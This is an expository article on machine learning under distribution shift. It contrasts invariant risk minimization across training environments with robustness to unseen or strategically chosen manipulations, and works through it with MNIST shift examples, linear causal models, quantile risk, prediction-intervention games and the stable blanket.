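# Robustness to unseen manipulations and invariance across known environments: two different goals in machine learning

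## What the two goals are and where the distinction was drawn

Machine learning models are often used on data that differ from their training data, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner or a customer changes an answer on a form. This is called *distribution shift*, and researchers have pursued two goals in dealing with it. The first is invariance across observed environments, which means using data from several settings to find a single prediction rule that is the best one in all of them. The second is robustness to unseen manipulations, which means continuing to predict correctly when something alters the input in a way that was absent from training. A predictor can achieve the first goal and still fail completely at the second.

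In their reply to the peer reviewers of *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020), Zhang, Zhang and Li gave a small example of this. Their thought experiment used invariant risk minimization (IRM) to train a classifier on two versions of MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. One version has the digits in the centre, and the other has every digit shifted 50% to the left. IRM looks for what holds in both versions. They judged that the classifier would very likely fail on digits shifted 50% to the right, but they did not report running the experiment.

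### Environments, interventions and manipulations

An *environment*, or domain, is a setting, such as a hospital or a camera, that yields data from one probability distribution. The centred digits form one environment and the left-shifted digits another. Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), pools the examples from all environments and minimizes their average error, or empirical risk.

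*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses pictures of cows and camels to explain what is lost when data from different environments are pooled. Most photographed cows stand on green pasture and most camels in desert, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other stand on grass. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries but differs in strength, which suggests that it is an accident of where people took the pictures. The link between cows and their shape does not vary. Arjovsky and colleagues based a training rule on this difference. Their method looks for features of the input for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Grass is not such a feature, because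 the probability that a picture with grass shows a cow differs between the countries.

Many researchers in this field use a *structural causal model* to state what may change between environments and what stays the same. The model is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and random noise. An *intervention* replaces the equation for one variable and leaves the others unchanged. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) uses interventions to describe possible test data. A common alternative is to allow every distribution within some statistical distance of the training data. Interventions can produce data that are far from the training data by any of the usual measures, but the other equations still hold.

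Zhang and colleagues model an image of a handwritten digit as having three kinds of cause: the digit itself, traits that nobody can alter from outside, such as writing style, and factors that somebody can alter, such as position or rotation. A *manipulation* is an intervention on the third kind, so it changes the image but not the true digit. Changing the digit itself would not count, because that would also change the correct answer.

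### Why the first two settings leave the third one open

No picture belongs to both training environments, because a digit in the centre and a digit at the left edge cover different pixels. A single rule can therefore be the best one in both environments by treating centred pictures one way and left-shifted pictures another, and a large network has more than enough capacity to do this. Such a rule satisfies IRM's condition even if it doesn't represent position separately from shape.

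*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) gives the general version of this step. Under *covariate shift*, environments differ only in which inputs occur, and the right answer for a given input stays the same. The raw input then already meets the invariance condition, so any predictor counts as invariant and there is no reason to expect IRM to do better than ERM.

Two classifiers, A and B, could both be correct on every centred and every left-shifted digit but differ on right-shifted digits, where A is still correct and B always answers "7". They would have the same training error and the same invariance penalty, since IRM also computes that penalty from training pictures. Any other measure that depends only on their answers in the first two environments would also be equal, so agreement between centred and left-shifted digits gives no reason to prefer A. Adding another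 million digits of the same two sorts would not change this. Preferring A requires an assumption about how the right answers continue beyond the training pictures. Christiansen and colleagues prove a version of this for regression. They show that when interventions move the inputs outside the range of the training data, generalization requires strong assumptions about the function that links inputs to target.

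In practice the assumptions come from the network's architecture, its training procedure and what it learned earlier, so whether the outcome resembles A or B is an empirical question. There is some evidence on it, though from ordinary training and not from IRM. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) describes a network that trained on letters all over a canvas, with each letter confined to its own area. When tested on every letter at every location, the network recognized each letter only in the area where it had learned it, even though it had seen other letters in the rest of the canvas.

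*Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Biscione and Bowers, 2020) shows that convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, are not invariant to position by design, contrary to a common assumption. It also shows that they can learn this invariance from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, or from much simpler data in which the items move across the whole canvas. "Very likely to fail" is therefore a reasonable prediction for a network trained from scratch on the two sets of digits, but a much less reasonable one for a network with broad pretraining, for which a digit on the right is hardly unseen. The experiment would also need a larger canvas, because MNIST digits fill most of their frame and a shift by half the frame would push part of the digit out of view.

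### The exchange of 2020

The example answered a reviewer's complaint. Zhang and colleagues had proposed deep CAMA, a classifier that models manipulations explicitly and can adjust itself to unlabelled test images. They had also set IRM aside as a method that does not consider unseen manipulations. In the reviews of *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, one of the four reviewers objected that the two methods need comparable knowledge, since IRM requires only the information that a manipulation has occurred, not which one. The reviewer also found the phrase "unseen manipulation" ambiguous, because the introduction and the training sets in the experiments did not seem to fit the same meaning.

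The authors confirmed that their training procedure requires only information about whether data are clean or manipulated. They also said that IRM handles one kind of input at a time, and that it is designed to find representations that stay invariant when the environment changes, which does not necessarily give robustness to manipulations absent from every environment. They illustrated this with the left and right shifts.

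The reviewer had a reasonable point on the narrow question, because a flag with the values "clean" and "manipulated" is an environment label, which is what IRM takes as input. The authors don't dispute this and correctly reply that the same information can serve two different ends, but they don't address a difference in what the methods receive later. Much of Deep CAMA's advantage comes from *test-time adaptation*, which means updating on unlabelled images that already carry the new manipulation. IRM gets no such images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats these as separate problems. With unlabelled inputs from the target setting, a method can measure how they differ from the training inputs, but without them it has to infer stable structure from the training environments alone. A fair comparison on right-shifted digits would have to give both methods the same access to unlabelled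 test images.

After the reply, the reviewer considered the main concern settled, kept the score unchanged and advised the authors to state what information their method has during training. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) favoured the paper despite mixed reviews, but called its causal side more decorative than necessary. The published version omits the left-and-right example. Its related-work passage notes that IRM uses environment labels, and that the new method handles unseen manipulations without relying on information about domain shifts. This is close to the claim the reviewer had originally questioned, and the better argument appears only in the review file.

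### What IRM enforces and what its authors hope for

Arjovsky and colleagues, who introduced IRM, want a predictor that performs well across a large set of unseen but related environments, including hypothetical ones in which someone switches off the Sun. Their training procedure enforces only low error and invariance across the training environments. They acknowledge this gap and devote a section of theory to the conditions under which these properties extend to the wider set. The distinction is therefore less between groups of researchers than between what a method enforces in training and what its users hope for afterwards.

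The same paper also places shifted digits outside IRM's main purpose. It closes with an imagined conversation between two students. One says that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to believe a predictor will generalize beyond the inputs that the training environments collectively cover. The other describes IRM as a way to discover *unknown* invariances, and contrasts it with the usual ways of imposing *known* ones, such as convolutions for translation, or data augmentation. Someone who already knows that position doesn't affect a digit's identity can add digits in all positions to the training set.

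IRM is more useful when the relation between a misleading feature and the target changes, as it does between grass and cows. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows that under covariate shift, ERM and IRM arrive at the same solution and need similar amounts of data. But when a hidden common cause links the misleading feature to the target, or the feature is itself an effect of the target, ERM keeps using the feature even with infinite data in the linear and polynomial models the paper analyses, while IRM gets close to the right predictor. Experiments on four variants of a coloured-digit task agreed with the theory. IRM was far ahead on three, and neither method clearly won on the covariate-shift variant. The left-and-right example is a case of covariate shift, so it shows a limit that IRM shares with ERM and is no evidence that IRM is the worse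 choice.

### Four grades of "unseen"

The reviewer also complained that "unseen" is ambiguous, a point that deserves more attention than it got. No method withstands every possible change, so a claim of robustness is meaningful only if it specifies the changes it covers. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the theory of the subject as a way to state, test and exploit assumptions about the shift. The usual measure of robustness is the *robust risk*, a predictor's largest expected error over a stated set of possible test distributions. The word "unseen" is used for four quite different kinds of change.

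The mildest is *greater strength* of a known shift, where the test environment differs in the same respect as the training environments do, but by more. Arjovsky and colleagues built such a case from MNIST by colouring each digit red or green. The task was to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random so that shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour agreed with the label for 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% at test. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. The two training environments had already shown that the link between colour and label varies, although its reversal at test looks drastic. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* explicitly assumes that variation across training environments is representative of later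 variation, except that later shifts may be larger.

A shift in a *new direction* is harder to handle. The direction of a shift is the combination of input variables along which it moves the data. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study shifts that add a random amount to the inputs, including test shifts along combinations that no training environment moved. The training data are then compatible with several values of the robust risk, and the true value can't be determined from them. The right-shifted digit is an example if the data are described by pixels rather than position. It moves along the same axis as a left-shifted digit, but the network receives pixels, and the digit covers columns at the right edge that were dark in practically every training picture. Whether a direction is new therefore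 depends on the variables used to describe the data, and for a trained model the relevant variables are its inputs.

A new type of manipulation is a different kind of change. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) studied deliberate attacks on image classifiers. Researchers had mostly tested defences against one family of attacks, in which the attacker alters pixel values within a small numerical bound. Kang and colleagues assembled a more varied set, including four new attacks they designed, and found that existing defences gave little robustness to attacks not used in training.

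Finally, someone may *choose the change in response to the deployed model*. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, give the example of an insurer whose pricing formula uses a car's colour and its number of safety features. Both correlate with claims, but only the safety features affect them. A customer who can query the formula for quotes could lower the premium by installing safety features, which changes both the predicted and the true risk, or by picking another colour, which may change only the prediction. Only the colour change is therefore a manipulation in the sense defined above. Data from before the formula's launch cannot record this behaviour, because customers have no reason to switch colour unless the formula uses it.

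Greater strength, new direction and new type describe what is new about a change. A response to the model is defined by who chooses the change and when, so it can occur with any of the other three or with none of them. For example, the customer's new colour may well be the most common one in the insurer's records.

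## The two goals as mathematical problems

A learner has data from a set of training environments, $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$, and must make predictions in a larger set, $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$, that contains them. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives the example of using data from ten countries to make predictions for all the others. In each environment $e$, the inputs $X^e$ and the target $Y^e$ have their own joint distribution, and the *risk* $R^e(f)$ of a prediction rule $f$ is its expected error there. Most of the theory uses squared error, so that $R^e(f)=\mathbb{E}[(Y^e-f(X^e))^2]$. Invariance is a constraint that $f$ must satisfy on $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$, and robustness means keeping the risk low over $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$.

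### Invariance as a constraint

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, apply the constraint to subsets of the input variables. A subset $S$ is invariant if

$$Y^e \mid X^e_S \ \text{ has the same distribution for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}.$$

Their procedure, *invariant causal prediction*, tests every subset of the variables and keeps those that belong to all the subsets that pass. If the environments do not act on the target directly and no hidden factor influences both the inputs and the target, then with a probability that the user chooses, such as 95%, every variable the procedure keeps is a causal parent of the target. Bühlmann points out that this guarantee holds even if the environments do not differ. Every subset should then pass, including the empty one, and the procedure keeps nothing.

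An empty answer is acceptable in a search for causes but useless for prediction. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) therefore choose, among the subsets that pass, the one with the lowest prediction error on held-out data. When the environments are all alike, their method uses every input.

For images, no subset of pixels is a plausible set of causes, so IRM puts the constraint on learned features instead. A function $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues write the problem as

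$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}.$$

Each constraint contains an optimization problem of its own, which makes this version impractical for a large network. The practical version fixes $w$ at the number 1 and replaces the constraints with a penalty:

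$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} \Big( R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \Big).$$

The gradient measures how much multiplying the output by a number slightly different from 1 would change the risk in an environment. If the gradient is zero in every environment, rescaling the output would not reduce the risk in any of them.

The two definitions of invariance differ slightly. With squared error, IRM requires only the mean of the target, given the features, to be equal across environments, while invariant causal prediction requires the whole conditional distribution to be equal. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a chain in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, where the noise in $Y$ has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression on both inputs gives $X_2$ a weight of 10/11 in the first environment and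 20/21 in the second, so it is not invariant. A regression on $X_1$ alone gives a weight of 1 in both. This regression meets IRM's definition but not that of invariant causal prediction, because the variance of its errors differs between environments.

Whether IRM's constraint rules out an unreliable input also depends on the loss. Kühne and colleagues construct a case with a yes-or-no target and an input that copies it with an error rate of 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on the training environment. If the loss only counts wrong answers, repeating the input is the best way to use it in all three environments, so IRM's constraint holds. In a test environment with an error rate of 80%, the same rule is right only 20% of the time. A squared loss on predicted probabilities would have revealed the differences in error rate during training.

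A user of either method must label the environments, choose a loss and a class of rules, and set a significance level or the weight $\lambda$. None of these choices describes the test environments, so the user cannot specify which changes to protect against.

### Robustness as an objective

The worst-case version of robustness is

$$\min_f\ \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R^e(f).$$

Here the user must specify the set $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$, and the solution depends on this choice. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) note in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* that nobody can solve this problem from a finite number of training environments without restricting how environments may differ. Christiansen and colleagues restrict the differences by listing the permitted interventions. Arjovsky and colleagues permit almost any intervention on the inputs,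 such as setting one input to a million. They also let the noise in the target vary within a finite range, but they require the mean of the target given its parents to stay the same.

Taking the maximum over only the training environments gives a much weaker goal. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under regularity conditions, a rule that minimizes the largest training risk is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, so the method amounts to ERM with different weights. In the chain example, it predicts well for noise levels between the two training levels, but it still relies on $X_2$.

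Worst-case rules can be too cautious, because the worst environment may be a very improbable one. If the user is willing to assume that environments come at random from some distribution $Q$, the average risk is an alternative:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\,R^e(f).$$

A low average can hide very poor results in a minority of environments. Eastwood and colleagues propose something in between, the *quantile risk*, which is the level that the risk stays below in a fraction $\alpha$ of environments:

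$$\min_{f,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{e\sim Q}\{R^e(f)\le t\}\ge\alpha.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ this minimizes the median risk, and with $\alpha=1$ it minimizes the worst-case risk, ignoring environments of probability zero. The user chooses $\alpha$ but does not have to specify $Q$. The method treats the training environments as draws from $Q$ and estimates the distribution of risks from the training risks, with some smoothing to allow for risks larger than those seen in training. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the number of environments and the number of examples grow.

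It is reasonable to assume that the training and test environments are drawn from the same distribution if the training data come from a random sample of hospitals and the model will be used in other hospitals in the same country. The assumption is much less convincing for a manipulation that somebody invents after training, because the test environment is then not drawn from that distribution.

### An example with two inputs

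The following model is small enough to compute everything by hand:

$$X_1=A_1+n_1,\qquad X_2=A_2+n_2,\qquad Y=X_1+X_2+u.$$

The noises $n_1$, $n_2$ and $u$ are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. $n_1$ is independent of the other two, but $n_2$ and $u$ have covariance 0.8, as they would if a hidden factor influenced both. $A_1$ and $A_2$ are shifts, each constant within an environment. In one of the two training environments, both shifts are zero. In the other, only $A_1$ is nonzero.

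Both inputs are causes of $Y$ with a coefficient of 1, so the causal predictor is $X_1+X_2$. Its error is $u$, and its risk is 1 in every environment. But during training $X_2$ equals $n_2$, which is correlated with $u$. The best guess of $u$ is $0.8X_2$, and adding it gives the rule $X_1+1.8X_2$. The remaining error is $u-0.8n_2$, with variance $1-1.28+0.64=0.36$. Shifting $X_1$ doesn't affect this calculation, so the rule is optimal in both training environments, with the same risk and the same distribution of errors. It therefore solves IRM's problem. ERM and minimizing the larger of the two training risks also give this rule.

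The causal predictor violates IRM's constraint. On the unshifted data, multiplying $X_1+X_2$ by 1.4 would reduce the risk from 1 to 0.68, so a multiplier of 1 is not optimal. Invariant causal prediction is more conservative. Both $\{X_1, X_2\}$ and $\{X_1\}$ pass its test, because an $X_2$ that never shifts acts like additional noise in $Y$. The procedure keeps only $X_1$, which is a cause, but predicting from $X_1$ alone has a risk of 3.6.

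Now let a test environment shift $X_2$ by an amount $a$. The error of the invariant rule becomes $u-0.8(n_2+a)$, so the two risks are

$$R(X_1+1.8X_2)=0.36+0.64a^2,\qquad R(X_1+X_2)=1.$$

The invariant rule and the causal predictor have equal risk at $a=1$, a shift of one standard deviation. The invariant rule has lower risk for smaller shifts, but at $a=5$ its risk is 16.36, compared with 1 for the causal predictor.

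Neither rule is best for every purpose. A rule of the form $X_1+bX_2$ has risk $1-1.6(b-1)+(b-1)^2(1+a^2)$, which is smallest at $b=1+0.8/(1+a^2)$. The best weight on $X_2$ thus depends on the shifts that the user wants to cover:

| Objective | What the user specifies about test shifts of $X_2$ | Best weight $b$ | Risk by that objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance across the training environments | nothing | 1.80 | 0.36 |
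| Average risk | normal distribution, mean 0, variance 1 | 1.40 | 0.68 |
| Quantile risk, $\alpha=0.95$ | the same distribution | 1.17 | 0.87 |
| Worst case, bounded | any shift from −5 to 5 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| Worst case, unbounded | any shift at all | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The causal predictor is the limit as the shifts grow, or as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Eastwood and colleagues prove a general version of the result for $\alpha$ and give conditions under which their method recovers the causal predictor in that limit. Christiansen and colleagues stress that when interventions are bounded, non-causal rules can have a lower worst-case risk than the causal predictor.

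All rows after the first assume that the user knows the model, which the training data do not determine. Suppose the truth were $Y=X_1+1.8X_2+v$, where $v$ is independent noise with variance 0.36. Both training environments would look the same as before, but $X_1+1.8X_2$ would now be the causal predictor, and its risk would stay at 0.36 however far $X_2$ moved. Estimating the quantile risk from the two training environments would not help, because this predictor has a risk of 0.36 in both, and those risks do not show that it could do worse elsewhere. A user can therefore state the robust objective precisely without being able to compute its solution.

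*Anchor regression*, a method that Bühlmann describes, illustrates the difference between the strength of a shift and its direction. It splits the error of a linear rule into the part that varies with the environments and the rest, and it minimizes the mean square of the rest plus $\gamma$ times the mean square of the varying part. This sum equals the worst-case risk over a class of shifts that are limited to directions that occurred in training and whose permitted size grows with $\gamma$. In the example, the error of $X_1+1.8X_2$ does not vary with $A_1$, so anchor regression returns that rule for every positive $\gamma$. A larger $\gamma$ protects against larger shifts of $X_1$, which cannot harm this rule anyway, but not against shifts of $X_2$.

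### When the goals coincide

The two goals have the same solution if the invariance extends from the training environments to all of $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ and $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains sufficiently drastic changes. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove this for a subset $S$ of the inputs. They assume that the distribution of $Y$ given $X_S$ is the same in all training environments, which a learner can test. They also assume that it stays the same in the test environment, which a learner cannot test. They consider this second assumption strong but doubt that anyone can prove much about unseen environments without something like it. They allow every test distribution that satisfies this assumption and a technical condition on densities. Over this set, the rule $f_S(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_S=x_S]$ has the smallest worst-case risk of all continuous rules, including those that use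 inputs outside $S$.

The proof pairs each distribution in the set with a companion that has the same joint distribution of $X_S$ and $Y$, but in which the remaining inputs are independent of both. The companion still satisfies the assumption, so it also belongs to the set. Under the companion, the remaining inputs carry no information about $Y$, so no rule has lower risk than $f_S$. Because $f_S$ ignores those inputs, its risk is the same under both distributions. Any other rule therefore has at least as much risk under the companion as $f_S$ has under the original.

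The argument works only if the companion is in the set. In practice, some possible intervention on the remaining inputs must be strong enough to destroy their relation to the target. If all the possible changes are mild, a rule that uses those inputs may be better than one that ignores them, even in the worst case.

The causal parents are such a subset $S$ if no intervention changes the target's own equation. In Bühlmann's statement of this condition, the target is the same function of its parents and a noise term in every environment, and the noise is independent of the parents and has the same distribution everywhere. The distribution of the target given its parents depends only on that function and that noise, so it is the same in every environment. Bühlmann calls the proof trivial and traces the observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. Arjovsky and colleagues say that, for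 the interventions they permit, three properties are equivalent: invariance across $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$, the smallest possible worst-case risk, and prediction from the parents alone. However, a learner can check invariance only on $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$.

The learner must also know the function $f_S$ wherever the test inputs fall. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues mostly work with linear relations, for which data from one region determine the function everywhere. No comparable assumption is available for images, which is why the right-shifted digit is difficult.

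The two-input example violates Bühlmann's condition, because the noise $u$ is not independent of the parent $X_2$. Once $X_2$ shifts by $a$, the best prediction from both inputs is $X_1+1.8X_2-0.8a$, which differs between environments. The parents are therefore not an invariant subset over $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$, and the theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues does not apply. The causal *function* $X_1+X_2$ is still worst-case optimal, and *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) gives two general reasons. In a linear model, the causal function is the only worst-case solution if interventions can create unlimited variation in every direction of the inputs, since any other weights then have unlimited risk. In both linear and nonlinear models, the causal function is also worst-case optimal if one of the possible interventions removes the hidden link between inputs and noise. In the example,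 setting $X_2$ by an independent random draw does this. The inputs then contain no information about $u$, so every rule has a risk of at least 1, and the causal function's risk never exceeds 1 in any environment.

A rule that is best in the worst case need not be best on average. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues compare the invariant rule with ordinary pooled regression when one input, $Z$, is an effect of the target $Y$. In their setup, $Z$ equals $\gamma Y$ plus noise, and the coefficient $\gamma$ varies randomly between environments. If $\gamma$ has mean zero, the invariant rule predicts at least as well as the pooled one in an average new environment. If the mean is nonzero, they can guarantee this only when $\gamma$ varies enough. On a dataset of schools, their method did no better than pooling, and they suspect that the schools were too similar for invariance to help.

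### When somebody chooses the intervention

So far $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ has been a list of things that might happen. Kühne and colleagues study the case in which somebody picks from the list after seeing the prediction rule. In their *prediction-intervention game*, a leader announces a rule $f$. A follower then chooses the environment $e$ that maximizes the follower's own utility $V_e(f)$ by intervening on certain inputs, and the leader bears the resulting risk. The leader's problem is

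$$\min_f\ \sup_{e\in\mathcal{E}^*(f)} R^e(f),\qquad \mathcal{E}^*(f)=\arg\max_{e} V_e(f).$$

The leader must know which inputs the follower can alter but may not know what the follower wants. Unlike in the worst-case problem, the test distribution depends on $f$.

In the car-insurance example, the insurer is the leader and the customer is the follower. If the formula ignores colour and uses only the safety features, the customer can lower the premium only by making a claim less likely. Kühne and colleagues present this as a general advantage of predicting from the target's parents, because a follower who cares only about the prediction then gains nothing by altering the target's effects.

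American credit scoring provides a real example. For a fee, companies add loan applicants, in name only, as authorized users of strangers' credit card accounts that have good histories. The account's history enters the applicant's credit record, but the applicant is no more likely to repay. By one estimate, a single such account moves 28% of "subprime" borrowers and 35% of "near-prime" borrowers into a better credit category. In 2007 FICO, a large score developer, announced that its next model would ignore authorized-user accounts. After warnings that this might break the rules on accounts that spouses share, it gave the accounts less weight instead. Removing a variable that people can manipulate can reduce accuracy. In this case, leaving out authorized-user accounts made no statistically significant difference to overall accuracy but clearly reduced it for applicants with two or fewer accounts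 of their own.

### The stable blanket

Using only the parents often discards more than necessary, because the follower cannot manipulate some effects of the target. Suppose an insurer wants to predict whether an applicant has diabetes. Body weight is a cause of the disease. A blood sugar reading and the answers on a questionnaire are both effects of the disease, but the applicant can falsify only the answers. The make of the meter influences the reading and is unrelated to the disease. A sensible insurer would use the weight, the reading and the make of the meter, which helps interpret the reading, and would ignore the questionnaire.

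The *stable blanket* makes this choice systematic. In a causal graph, the children of $Y$ are the variables whose equations contain $Y$, and its descendants also include the children's children, and so on. Let $F$ be the set of children of $Y$ that the follower can alter, together with all descendants of those children. The stable blanket consists of

- the parents of $Y$,
- the children of $Y$ that are not in $F$,
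- the other parents of those children.

The distribution of $Y$ given the stable blanket is the same whatever the follower does, provided that the follower cannot intervene on $Y$ itself and there are no hidden common causes. Kühne and colleagues show that, among all rules that avoid the variables in $F$, the one based on the stable blanket has the lowest risk in every environment. Given the stable blanket, the other variables outside $F$ add no information about $Y$, so the mean of $Y$ given the blanket is the best prediction possible from variables outside $F$. The parents are also outside $F$, so a rule based on them alone cannot have lower risk in any environment.

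The follower may respond differently to the two rules, so this result alone does not show which is better for the leader. Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket is still never worse than the parents for two kinds of follower. An *adversary* wants to maximize the leader's risk. The stable blanket's risk is no higher than the parents' in any environment, so its maximum risk is no higher either. A *self-interested* follower wants a high (or low) average prediction and is penalized for altering the inputs. Under either rule, the average prediction in an environment equals the average of $Y$ there, so the follower makes the same move, and the leader does at least as well with the stable blanket.

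If the follower has a different aim, the order can reverse. In the paper's counterexample, the follower sets $X_1$ to 0 or 1 and wants the average *squared* prediction to be small. The target equals 1 with probability 1/2 when $X_1=0$ and 1/3 when $X_1=1$, and a further variable reveals the target only when $X_1=1$. If the leader predicts from the parent $X_1$ alone, the follower chooses $X_1=1$, and the leader's risk is 2/9. With the stable blanket, the predictions at $X_1=1$ would be 0 or 1, and their average square would be larger than at $X_1=0$. The follower therefore chooses $X_1=0$, where the extra variable is useless and the leader's risk is 1/4. This aim is unusual, since most applicants simply want a better score, but the example shows that the theorem does not hold without its assumption about the follower.

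In simulations with an adversarial follower, a rule based on all variables did well when the interventions were weak, but its error rose sharply as they became stronger. In the linear version, the errors of rules based on the parents or the stable blanket stayed constant, and the stable blanket's error was lower.

### When the stable blanket is optimal in the worst case

A leader who does not know the follower's aim can minimize the worst-case risk, which is an upper bound on the risk in the game. The theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues is of limited help here, because it shows only that each invariant subset $S$ is optimal against its own set of test distributions. It therefore cannot be used to rank the subsets.

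Kühne and colleagues keep the set of environments fixed and prove that the stable blanket is worst-case optimal among all rules if strong enough interventions are possible. For every environment, the set must contain another in which the stable blanket's variables have the same distribution, but the variables in $F$ carry no information about $Y$ beyond what is in the other inputs. This second environment serves as the companion distribution from the earlier proof. The condition holds, for instance, if the follower can replace every alterable child of $Y$ with pure noise and no other child of $Y$ is downstream of an alterable one. It may fail if the follower can make only small adjustments.

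The requirement about downstream children is necessary for a general guarantee. Let $Y$ be a fair coin flip and $X_2$ an effect of it that the follower controls. A second effect, $X_1$, copies $Y$ perfectly when $X_2=0$ and with a small error probability $p$ when $X_2=1$. Since $X_1$ is downstream of $X_2$, both belong to $F$ and the stable blanket is empty. The corresponding rule always predicts 1/2, with a squared error of 1/4. But a rule that uses $X_1$ has a risk of at most $p(1-p)$ whatever the follower does, because the follower can only make the copy slightly unreliable. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) gives a related result, in which a rule that uses all the stable information has a larger worst-case risk than one that uses part of it. When a condition on the graph doesn't rule this out, the paper proposes computing the worst-case risk for each subset and choosing the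 subset with the smallest.

In the two-input example, $X_2$ causes the target and shares a hidden factor with it. Kühne and colleagues note that once such a variable can shift, the graph does not guarantee invariance for any subset, whether or not the subset includes that variable.

IRM can find invariant rules that do not come from selecting a subset of the variables. In another of their examples, $Y$ is standard normal noise, $X_1=\delta+Y+\varepsilon_1$ and $X_2=\delta+\varepsilon_2$. The environment determines $\delta$, and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent standard normal noises. The difference $X_1-X_2$ cancels $\delta$, so the rule $(X_1-X_2)/3$ has the same error distribution, with a risk of 2/3, in every training environment. It also satisfies IRM's constraint. The stable blanket is empty, so a rule based on it predicts 0 and has a risk of 1. But the cancellation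 depends on $\delta$ entering both inputs. If an intervention replaces $X_1$ with independent noise and leaves $X_2$ unchanged, the risk of the difference rule becomes $1+(2+\delta^2)/9$, which is 4 for $\delta=5$. The training data could not reveal this failure because $\delta$ shifted both inputs together in every training environment.

Whether this matters to the leader depends on what the follower wants. Suppose $\delta=-1$ and the follower, who wants a low average prediction, can either randomize $X_1$ or leave it alone. Randomizing would raise the difference rule's average prediction from 0 to 1/3, so the follower leaves $X_1$ alone and the leader's risk stays at 2/3. The worst-case criterion would favour the stable blanket, whose worst-case risk is 1, compared with 4/3 for the difference rule. A leader who knows the follower's aim can therefore achieve a lower risk than one who guards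 against every possible move.

The leader needs the causal graph to find the stable blanket. When the graph is unknown, Kühne and colleagues search for subsets that are invariant across several training environments and predict well. Such a subset may lose its invariance after deployment, so even unlimited data from those environments would not guarantee that the search finds the stable blanket.

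## What a limited set of environments can teach

A predictor that is invariant in all the training environments may not be invariant in a new one. Several theorems establish how many training environments are enough to prevent this. The number ranges from two to exponentially many, depending on what the learner may assume about how environments differ.

### Counting environments in a linear model

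Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse IRM in a model with two groups of features. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the features are Gaussian:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The *invariant* features $z_c$ depend on the label in the same way in every environment. The $d_e$ *environmental* features $z_e$, which might describe the grass behind a cow, have a mean and variance that differ between environments. The learner has unlimited data from $E$ training environments, but it observes $x=f(z_c,z_e)$ rather than the features themselves, where $f$ mixes the features without losing information. The intended solution is the best predictor that uses only $z_c$.

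When $f$ and the learned features are linear, IRM's success depends on whether the number of training environments, $E$, exceeds the dimension of the environmental features, $d_e$. If $E>d_e$, every useful predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the environmental features, except in degenerate cases. If $E\le d_e$ and the environments' means are linearly independent, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training risk than the intended predictor. IRM then does not select the intended predictor, because it minimizes training risk among the predictors that satisfy its constraint.

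The proof constructs a combination of environmental features that satisfies the constraint as an invariant feature would. In this model, the best weight on a single feature is twice its mean for $y=+1$, divided by its variance. If a combination has the same ratio of mean to variance in every training environment, the same classifier is optimal in all of them. Finding such a combination means solving $E$ linear equations in $d_e$ unknowns, which is generally possible only if $E\le d_e$.

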